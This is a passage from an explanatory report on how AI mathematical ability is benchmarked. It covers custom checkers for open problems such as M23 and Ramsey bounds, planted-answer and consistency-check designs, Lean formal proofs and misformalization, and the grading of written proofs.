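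The other record concerns Ramsey numbers. R(k, k) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either k who all know one another or k who are all strangers to one another. Mathematicians had shown that it grows no faster than roughly 3.7992^k, and GPT-5.4 Pro lowered the base to 3.6961. For k = 100, that makes the main term of the bound about 16 times smaller.

Because no program could confirm this by trying every k, the checker relies on a theorem that Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei proved in 2024. Under this theorem, a bound holds if a certain function and two auxiliary functions together meet three conditions. The solver adjusts the first function by choosing a polynomial. GPT-5.4 Pro submitted the polynomial and the two auxiliary functions, and the checker tested the conditions. The item was possible only because mathematicians had already reduced the question to conditions a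 computer could check.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect candidate problems from the literature and then had experts narrow the list. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI instead asked working mathematicians to propose problems and had an editorial board of three mathematicians review them. The set grew from 14 problems in early 2026 to 50 on July 31.

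Epoch AI places each problem in one of four tiers by how much a solution would matter:

- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output.
- **Major Advance:** people across a broad area, such as number theory, would take notice.
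- **Breakthrough:** the solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

This makes the set useful as what Epoch AI calls a denominator. When AI solves a famous problem, a fixed list shows how many comparable problems it has failed to solve, which news reports don't.

One "Major Advance" problem asked for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, described by its Galois group. This group consists of the rearrangements of the polynomial's roots that preserve every equation with rational coefficients between them. For example, the four roots of x⁴ − 10x² + 1 are ±√2 ± √3. Each root and its negative add up to zero, and only 4 of the 24 possible rearrangements preserve this and every other such equation.

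The Mathieu group M23 consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements of 23 objects. It was the last of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups without a known polynomial. Solving Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* problem requires finding a polynomial for M23 of degree 23 whose coefficients are whole numbers of fewer than 100 digits. The problem's page gave estimates that 5 to 10 mathematicians had made serious attempts, that an expert would need 3 to 12 months, and that the problem was 95% to 99% likely to be solvable as stated.

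*The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) presented such a polynomial in August, about ten weeks after the work began at a workshop. Its largest coefficient has only 14 digits. The six mathematicians first calculated a related curve numerically, without controlling the errors, and then guessed the exact numbers behind the decimals. These steps proved nothing on their own, but software could check the final polynomial exactly. Guesses from decimals deserve more suspicion in HorizonMath, because its checker can often test only for a numerical match.

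Checking a solution doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. Huang and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, rule out approaches and devise computational strategies for the M23 problem. On August 11, Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans, because the authors' accounts didn't clearly credit AI with the core ideas. A day later, Epoch provisionally marked another of its problems, the 668-row Hadamard matrix, as solved by AI. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in any two-way comparison between humans and AI. The M23 result seems to fit the new label.

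Easy checking also lets more people take part. Chiou (2026) reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that amateurs and mathematicians raced to settle all 25,000 cases of another inverse Galois problem.

### Checking an algorithm

Solving some open problems requires a construction for every whole number, and no program can check every case. Epoch AI instead asks for an algorithm that takes a number and returns the construction for it. The checker runs the algorithm on a challenge set of numbers that have no known construction and are too large for one to be found by search. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them very probably contains a general method, though it could still fail on some other number.

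Epoch AI tests its checkers on solved variants of the open problems. For M23, the variant is to find a polynomial with the group M22, which mathematicians have known how to do for years. If a checker rejects a known solution, it has a bug. The variants also help interpret failures, since a model that solves the easier version can at least follow the instructions. But the variants can't test every part of a checker, because a solution to the open problem may take a form that no solution to the variant takes.

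### The first AI solution

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved one of the problems in March 2026. The problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not solve it then or in several later attempts. The task was to construct hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that are as large as possible without having a certain property. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and three other models later solved the problem too.

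Brian confirmed the solution. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, he calls it exciting and says he had wondered whether such an approach might work. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* later turned the construction into a formal proof.

On July 31, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. The lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old, which rules out a conjecture from 2019. In early March, Epoch AI had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. If designers re-examine a problem's importance mainly after AI solves it, they will make AI look less capable than it is. This is less of a concern for the July change, which Epoch AI made while revising the whole set, but reviewing solved and unsolved problems on the same schedule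 would be safer.

Between March and mid-September 2026, Epoch AI recorded solutions to the hypergraph, M23 and Hadamard problems in its change log, and also mentioned several problems that people had solved by actively directing AI. The number solved "by AI" therefore depends on whether the count includes the problem that Epoch AI later removed and those that people and AI solved together.

Epoch AI runs leading models on each problem four times, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. It retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Models tested months apart would therefore face different sets of problems, so Epoch AI doesn't give them percentage scores. It also retires a record once someone breaks it, because nobody has yet put as much effort into beating the new one. Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians’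 record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude took days to beat a record on which mathematicians had worked for years.

### Weaknesses and the designers' replies

A passing check isn't always a proof. Wang and colleagues call a formula that matches 20 digits a strong conjecture. Epoch AI also accepts some evidence short of proof, such as factoring certain large integers faster than any known method can. It argues that this greatly widens the choice of problems, and that any solution its checker accepts will almost certainly be interesting in some way. That seems reasonable, since mathematicians read every solution that passes, which is far less work than grading every attempt.

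Most of these checkers also can't confirm that a solution doesn't exist. They can verify three orthogonal Latin squares, but would reject a correct proof that no such squares exist. Epoch AI leaves such proofs to the usual mathematical review and updates the benchmark if mathematicians accept one. Requiring a formal proof avoids this problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom let systems either prove or disprove each conjecture.

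A model can fail because the object it is asked to find doesn't exist or is too large to check. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems, or 5 to 20 out of 50, are unsolvable as posed. It excludes problems that most mathematicians expect to have no solution, but keeps some on which they have no consensus. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about shapes. In September, Epoch AI removed a problem that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough to check.

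Epoch AI replies that successes are meaningful even if some problems are unsolvable, and that failures become meaningful when a model fails a whole tier. Suppose each of ten problems independently has a 40% chance of being unsolvable. The chance that all ten are unsolvable is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so a model that solves none of them has almost certainly failed at least one solvable problem. But the risks may not be independent, and the most ambitious problems may well be more likely to be unsolvable than the others.

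Custom checkers are expensive because mathematicians have to design and test one for each problem. Epoch AI sells access to its checkers to help pay for new problems, and as of September OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer must report any success to Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed the problem. HorizonMath publishes its checkers for free, so anyone can reproduce its results, but developers can also train against the checkers.

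Even an expensive checker can be unreliable. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their checkers couldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth), and the checker couldn't handle one of the methods of describing it. The other, a "Breakthrough" problem, asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. Epoch AI had warned from the start that some solutions might be harder to check than the mathematicians expected.

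The need for an object or an algorithm also biases both benchmarks toward constructions, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### Building a problem backward from its answer

Open problems are in limited supply, and each solution uses one up. A designer can instead create problems by **planting an answer**, which means choosing the answer first and then building a question around it. The simplest way is to pick two large primes and publish only their product. The designer knows the factors without factoring anything, and can make the next item harder by adding digits. The answer key has no mathematical mistakes as long as the multiplication is right.

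However, planting an answer can leave traces. For example, a designer could generate a social network of 10,000 people in which each pair has a 50% chance of being friends, then pick 300 people, make them all friends with one another, and ask the solver to find 300 mutual friends. The largest group of mutual friends formed by chance would have only about 20 people, so the planted group is almost certainly the only one of its size.

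But its members now have about 5,149 friends each, compared with 5,000 for everyone else. Because these numbers typically vary by only about 50 in either direction, a solver can list everyone with more than 5,149 friends. The list will contain about 150 members of the group and only about 14 outsiders, after which the rest of the group is easy to find. The designer meant to set a very hard search problem, but a solver can get most of the way by counting friends. A planted group of 30 would be much harder to spot, since membership would add only about 15 friends per person.

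Planted problems are hard only if the solver can't detect how the designer made them. They also tend to measure a specific skill, such as factoring, rather than the ability to solve problems that arise in research.

### Checking whether answers agree with one another

An evaluator can sometimes find errors without a key, a searchable object or a planted answer, by asking related questions. Consider the item about covering a 2-by-10 strip with dominoes, and imagine cutting the strip in the middle. Either no domino crosses the cut, which leaves two 2-by-5 strips to cover, or two dominoes cross it side by side, which leaves two 2-by-4 strips. If T(n) is the number of coverings of a strip of length n, it follows that

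T(10) = T(5)² + T(4)².

A program can ask a model for all three numbers and test this equation. The correct answers pass, because 8² + 5² = 89. If the model answers 8, 5 and 88, at least one answer is wrong, though the program can't tell which. The program should ask each question in a separate session, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get both better and worse over time, although a record can only improve. In a test of legal judgments, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

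In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both at 40 cents each. At least one bet pays a dollar, so the trader makes at least 20 cents. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so an evaluator can learn something about a model's accuracy before the events take place.

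The correlation could weaken if developers trained models to be consistent, because consistent answers can all be wrong. A model that answered 0 to all three domino questions would satisfy the equation, and a chess engine that rated every position a draw would always be consistent. An evaluator can detect such an engine by including a few positions with a forced checkmate.

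## Using formal proofs as answers

Most open problems in mathematics are about whether a general statement is true, so a solver has no grid or polynomial to submit. The solver can instead submit a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a program can check it.

### A Lean proof, line by line

This short theorem, with its proof, shows that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
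    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. `(a b : ℕ)` introduces two natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. `(ha : Odd a)` and `(hb : Odd b)` assume that both numbers are odd, and the labels `ha` and `hb` let the proof refer to these assumptions. The claim that a + b is even comes after the colon, and `:= by` begins the proof.

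Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines a number as odd if it equals 2m + 1 for some m. The third line takes such an m for the number a and labels the equation a = 2m + 1 as `hm`. The fourth line does the same for b, with b = 2n + 1. A number is even if it equals r + r for some r, so the last line sets r = m + n + 1 and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to show that a + b = r + r. For example, if a is 3 and b is 5, then m is 1, n is 2 and r is 4, so a + b and r + r are both 8. With r = m + n instead, the last line would fail, because r + r would be 6 in this example.

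`omega` is a fairly complicated program and could contain a bug. But procedures like this have to produce a detailed proof, which the *kernel*, a much smaller program at the core of Lean, checks against a fixed set of logical rules. A bug in `omega` may cause a good proof attempt to fail, but a wrong proof would still have to pass the kernel to be accepted.

Mathlib contains definitions such as `Odd` and `Even`, as well as many proved theorems that an author can cite by name. It already includes this theorem, so a single line could replace the last three lines. If a theorem isn't in Mathlib, the author has to prove it before using it.

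A benchmark gives the model only the statement, followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model has to replace `sorry` with a complete proof.

### Proving or disproving a conjecture

The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the statement is true. In FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of open problems associated with Paul Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom let the model prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable item.

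If each conjecture were posed as a true-or-false question, a solver would have at least a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Requiring a formal proof means that a correct guess alone gets no credit. A solver who has tested a conjecture in a million cases may be 99% sure it is true and still have no idea how to prove it.

Extra tries don't help a guesser either. A proof that passes on the 64th try is as valid and convincing as one that passes on the first, so the evaluator can let a model test drafts in Lean as often as its budget allows.

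A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. One candidate is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. If the axioms settle the question, the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each number, so a proof of any one of them would settle all three.

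### What a secure checker guarantees

Evaluators don't rely on a model's report that Lean accepted its proof. Epoch AI passes each submission to Comparator, a program from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Comparator has the evaluator's own copy of the statement and accepts a submission only under these conditions:

- The submission proves the identical statement, and the definitions behind the statement are identical too.
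- The proof uses only permitted axioms. Epoch AI permits Lean's three standard ones, which include the axiom of choice, a common assumption in set theory.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof again from the beginning, in an environment separate from the one where the model worked.

The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the separation between the two environments. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but predicts that false accepts will be exceedingly rare and not too hard to recognize.

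A comparison of two independent checkers supports this. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) first used SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of 492 conjectures. Comparator then re-checked all the model's submissions. It rejected the solutions to five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources, so the total fell to 144. None of the seven disagreements was about whether the reasoning was valid, which is a much better record than the model graders had with short answers.

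No checker can confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning. The evaluator has to trust whoever wrote it.

### OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős

The conjectures in OEIS Open come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A team at Google DeepMind started from 2,649 open conjectures, had Gemini choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used a Gemini-based agent to write them in Lean. Adamczewski used 492 of these and drew a random subset of 100, called Lite, for runs with larger budgets. The table compares the results with those of FrontierMath Erdős.

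| Benchmark | Model | Budget per conjecture | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open (492 conjectures) | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| OEIS Open | GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% |
| OEIS Open | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% |
| OEIS Open Lite (100) | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| OEIS Open Lite | GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43% |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68) | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | $300 | 2 conjectures |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 | $300 | none |

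Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the open conjectures in one set and none in the other, even though it had a larger budget per conjecture for the second set. Knowing that a problem is open therefore tells us little about how hard it is.

Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and a single prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. One of Sun's conjectures is about sums of two terms, where the first is the number of primes up to k(k + 1) and the second is the number of primes up to m(m + 1)/2. Sun conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written as such a sum in exactly one way. One of the Claude models disproved this for $41 by showing that 51,156 also has only one such sum, 58 + 51,098. An ordinary search program could have found the counterexample, so apparently nobody had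 looked that far. Proving in Lean that no other sum works was harder and required a prime-counting program with its own proof of correctness.

On OEIS Open, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points. If that trend continued, going from 44% to 64% on Lite would cost about $20,000 per conjecture. Neither a more elaborate agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference.

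For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting from the 652 problems then open on the website he runs. Each model got one attempt of up to 72 hours at each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the full run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. That is cheap for a result that could merit a paper in a high-level journal.

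In the same run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved the oldest conjecture on the list, which Erdős proposed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of 2, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that no such fraction exists.

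This solution cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it doesn't count toward the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts therefore ran past the limit, to more than $545. Epoch AI recalculated the costs afterward, but the correction isn't perfect, because the model had planned its work around a display that overstated how much money it had left.

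With larger budgets and different setups, the model solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two on every attempt, but two others on only one attempt in three. When a model is tested near the limit of its ability, its score partly depends on luck if it gets only one attempt per conjecture.

According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, 17 of the 68 conjectures had a solution from some source by October 29, and many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The rise from 2 to 17 does not show one model's progress under fixed conditions, because OpenAI used a different model and its researchers could publish a written proof first and add a Lean version later, whereas Epoch AI requires both the mathematics and the Lean code within one budget.

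On a public leaderboard for hard formalization problems, Lean lists Axiom Math's Axiom Prover first, with 264 solved. Participants submit their own solutions and Comparator has to accept them, so the count is reliable, but it doesn't include failed attempts or the cost of successful ones.

### Finding a value and proving it

Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) count 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved problems, many of which still lack a formal proof. The rest are supporting statements, such as textbook results and simple tests of definitions.

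Many problems ask for a value rather than a proof. The library handles them by giving the solver two gaps to fill. If it included the item about covering a 2-by-10 strip with dominoes, and `tilings` were a function that counts the coverings, the item might look like this:

```lean
def domino.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem domino : tilings 2 10 = domino.answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver replaces the first `sorry` with a number and the second with a proof that the number is correct. Someone who recognizes the Fibonacci sequence can fill in 89 at once, which would earn full marks if only the final answer were graded, but here they must also prove it. An evaluator could record the two steps separately to see how often a model finds the right value but can't prove it.

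The first line also fixes the type of the answer, which matters because the meaning of an expression in Lean can depend on the type. For natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down, so 1/2 and 1/2 × 2 are both 0. For rational numbers, 1/2 × 2 is 1. If the solver could choose the type, both 0 and 1 would be correct answers for 1/2 × 2.

Lean can't check whether an answer is informative. "The number of ways to cover the strip" is a true answer to the domino question, but it only repeats the question. For a count, the evaluator can require a numeral. If the answer is a function or a set, a person may have to decide whether it is informative.

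For a yes/no question, the library simply states the claim, and the solver proves it or its negation.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Of the 291 misformalizations corrected in Formal Conjectures, Firsching and colleagues attribute 48% to misrepresenting the original text, for instance by leaving out a condition, and 35% to overlooking how Lean represents mathematical objects. In one case, a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. The corrected version checks the coefficients only up to the highest power.

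Other errors began in the source. Mathematicians often leave out conditions that specialists take for granted, such as restricting a claim to sufficiently large numbers. Unless these conditions are written into the Lean statement, it includes every small exception. Several attempts to state Erdős Problem 978 in Lean showed that the original needed extra conditions, and the official wording changed as a result.

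An informal question can also have several reasonable formal versions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus ran on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. One of the other three used the word "density", which has more than one definition. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. All these proofs are valid, but a count of nine solved problems would be more than double the number of clear solutions.

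Misformalizations tend to raise scores, whereas a wrong answer key usually lowers them by making an item impossible. Adamczewski expects misformalized conjectures to be easier than the intended ones. For example, if an error makes a statement false, a model can earn the point by disproving it.

Misformalization matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open conjectures are misformalized, and a model resolves 80% of those but only 2% of the other 950. It will resolve 40 faulty statements and 19 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its apparent discoveries will come from faulty statements. Firsching and colleagues similarly report that when their automated provers resolve a statement in the library, manual inspection mostly reveals a misformalization.

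The risk seems smaller for OEIS Open, because conjectures about whole numbers need few complicated definitions. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved from this set and found no misformalizations. But Adamczewski did no further validation, and thinks at least some of the 492 statements are probably misformalized. Such errors affect the claim that a model resolved 30% of real open conjectures more than they affect the ranking, since faulty items that are easy to resolve should help all the models about equally.

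Firsching and colleagues checked how common such errors are in problems with known solutions by auditing a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems. They found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, and three were weaker than intended. The other four were impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect prover could score at most 96%.

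A designer can catch many of these errors by proving simple facts about each new definition. A test that 3x + 1 counts as a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such tests. It also runs automated provers on its statements, and people inspect any result that appears to settle an open problem. Epoch AI had to create 18 statements itself. AI wrote the Lean code for these, and Bloom compared it with the original problems.

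It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a solution. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, its Lean code used the statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical changes. That statement was published before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to fit the proof.

### The cost of working in Lean

To pose a problem in Lean, the author needs a formal definition of everything the problem mentions, and many modern mathematical objects don't have one. The blog post *Accelerating mathematics* gives the example of automorphic representations, which are central to the Langlands Program, a large web of conjectures connecting different parts of mathematics. The post predicts that just writing down their definition would be an extremely long project.

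The gaps affect which problems end up in benchmarks. About 62% of the statements in Formal Conjectures are labelled number theory and 31% combinatorics, compared with 2% for algebraic geometry. Erdős's interests explain part of this, since his problems make up nearly half the library, but his problems are popular partly because they are easy to state. Firsching and colleagues have written 251 files of additional definitions and results to widen the choice of problems, and are gradually contributing them to Mathlib.

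Formal proofs are also harder to write when they depend on theorems nobody has formalized. A written proof can cite a deep result in one sentence, but a solver working in Lean has to prove that result as well. An OpenAI model's proof about the Erdős unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed one deep theorem that wasn't in the library. A model with a $300 budget could find a correct written proof and still score zero because it ran out of money before formalizing it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that FrontierMath Erdős may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

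Firsching and colleagues measured how well models produce formal proofs of results that people have already proved. On the same set of 100 statements, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single response without tools, and 68% when it could test its code in Lean and revise it. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 26.5% to 62%. The models didn't receive the known proofs, so some of the remaining failures may come from not finding a proof rather than from not being able to write it in Lean. But the gains show how much a score can depend on access to Lean's error messages, so evaluators comparing two models should give them the same access.

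Comparator also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one unfinished step, even a routine one, gets the same result as a blank file. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* offers a partial remedy in its much simpler proof language. Its checker ignores minor slips in notation and identifies the first real error in a proof. In its tests with this checker, leading models often had a surprisingly good strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out. A pass/fail score would not distinguish them from models with no strategy.

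Some valuable results about a conjecture neither prove nor disprove it. Suppose a model shows that an Erdős conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Mathematicians would then know that the Erdős problem is at least as hard as Collatz, and might consider the matter closed for now. Epoch AI's checker would still give the model no credit.

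### Why Epoch AI uses both formats

Epoch AI requires Lean proofs in OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, while FrontierMath: Open Problems uses custom programs to check objects and algorithms. Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean mainly because most research problems have no checkable object to submit. Lean also avoids the known weaknesses of custom checkers, since all Lean items rely on the same kernel and a model can get credit for a disproof.

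The drawbacks they list are good reasons to keep some problems outside Lean. A mathematician can propose a problem for a purpose-built checker even if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, and the solver doesn't have to formalize anything. The Hadamard matrix with 668 rows shows the difference, because Formal Conjectures includes the same problem in Lean. With a purpose-built checker, a model only has to submit the grid of plus and minus signs. In Lean, it also has to prove that the grid works, but it could instead earn the point by proving that no such grid exists.

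When a problem's solution is an object and experts are fairly confident that the object exists, checking it directly therefore seems a better test of discovery than asking for a Lean proof. Lean is more useful when experts are less confident, and it is often the only automatic option for general statements.

### What the proofs of October 2026 settled

OpenAI's October 2026 releases show how much can remain uncertain even with Lean proofs. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, and its model formalized the argument for every one, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For the much larger release of October 6, OpenAI promised formal versions of "many of the proofs" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with more to follow.

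Two figures for the share soon appeared. The 42% that Leech and colleagues reported is a share of the 372 results, or about 156 of them. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The verified counts are nearly the same, and the percentages differ mainly because the release contained almost two manuscripts per result. By either count, most of the release still depended on written arguments.

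Some of those arguments also depended on one another. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. A complete Lean proof would have to include those two results, so it would check them too.

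Even when a formal proof exists, experts may still need to check the statement, and some statements need much more checking than others. In one of the October 6 results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mismatch with the intended claim. A statement that introduces several new definitions would take far longer to review, even if its proof were shorter.

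On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding values for yes/no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables, an exhaustive search may have to try 2ⁿ combinations. According to the hypothesis, any method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Researchers had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too, and those arguments lost their support.

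Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that people still had to examine the formal statement. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did so and judged it a correct version of the intended result. However, the statement gives a weaker bound on running time than the paper's main theorem. That bound is still subexponential, so the difference doesn't matter for the hypothesis, but anyone using the faster running time has to rely on the written proof.

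Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the new algorithm saves any work. For every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, it performs an exhaustive search. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could ever store an input large enough to benefit. The proof settles a central theoretical question but doesn't change how programmers solve logic problems.

The same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, proving that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November. The kernel can confirm that the mathematical objects in the proof satisfy the stated conditions, but only people who know the physics can judge whether those objects count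 as Yang–Mills theory.

A checked proof also doesn't show how a model found it. For the October 6 release, OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing per result, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to have cost $100 to $1,000. But it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can confirm the theorem but can't tell how much help the prompt contained. FrontierMath Erdős produced far fewer theorems, but every model worked without human guidance on a fixed list of problems, with a published setup and a stated budget.

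## What is lost when proofs are not graded, and how to grade them

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. If a test designer can't afford expert graders, the cheapest alternative is to score only the final answer. How much is lost by skipping the proof depends on how often a correct answer comes with a correct argument.

### Right answers with failed proofs

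Suppose several people vote on a proposal. Their votes have weights that may differ but add up to 1, and each person independently votes yes with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the yes votes have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.4 fails with three equal votes. Each vote has a weight of only 1/3, so the yes side needs at least two votes, and the chance of this is 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

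Mathematicians suspect that the answer is every p up to 1/3, together with 1/2 and 1. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, could prove only that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe four AI systems' attempts at this problem. Two systems claimed to prove the full suspected answer, but their proofs relied on lemmas that don't appear in the works they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them. Another system, ProofCouncil, proved only that p works when it equals 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k for k ≥ 6, and that it fails above 1/3 except at 1/2 and 1. The referees passed this partial answer and rejected the two complete ones, whereas a program that compared final answers with the suspected one would have done the opposite.

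Four of the ten problems in the batch asked a yes/no question, so we can compare the verdicts with the proofs. Of the 16 submissions on these problems, two argued for something false. The other 14 seem to have favored the right answer, but only eight of them (57%) contained a passing proof. Of the eight submissions without a passing proof, six still seem to have favored the right answer, so the guess probability is about 75%. Two of those six admitted that their proofs were incomplete.

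In one of the failures, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that a certain random process can't have more than one long-run equilibrium. But its proof used a theorem about almost all starting points as though it covered every starting point. Extending the result to every starting point was the main difficulty of the problem, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the error.

Richer answers are better evidence. On IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and about 49% on complete proofs. If every complete proof also led to the right final answers, these results suggest that about 65% of its right answers had a complete proof. This figure is rough because the two percentages don't cover exactly the same questions.

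### The gap in 2025

By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on the short-answer AIME. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also write proofs. It ran several models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release, which left almost no time for solutions to leak, and had experts grade the proofs. Most models scored below 5%, and none above 30%.

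The contrast with the AIME exaggerates the effect of grading proofs, because USAMO problems are also much harder. Models could already write correct proofs for easier problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs by language models, the models' accuracy was 35.1% on one set of USAMO problems and 37.8% on the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, but 87.5% on the preliminary round of the British olympiad and 92.0% on the final of the Irish one.

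*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* introduced IMO-Bench in late 2025. The benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it has both short-answer and proof problems at olympiad level. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0% on the short answers and 65.7% on the harder set of proofs. The short-answer scores alone would have made the systems look nearly equal, because the best models from other developers were only 6.9 points behind. On the proofs, the gap was 42.4 points.

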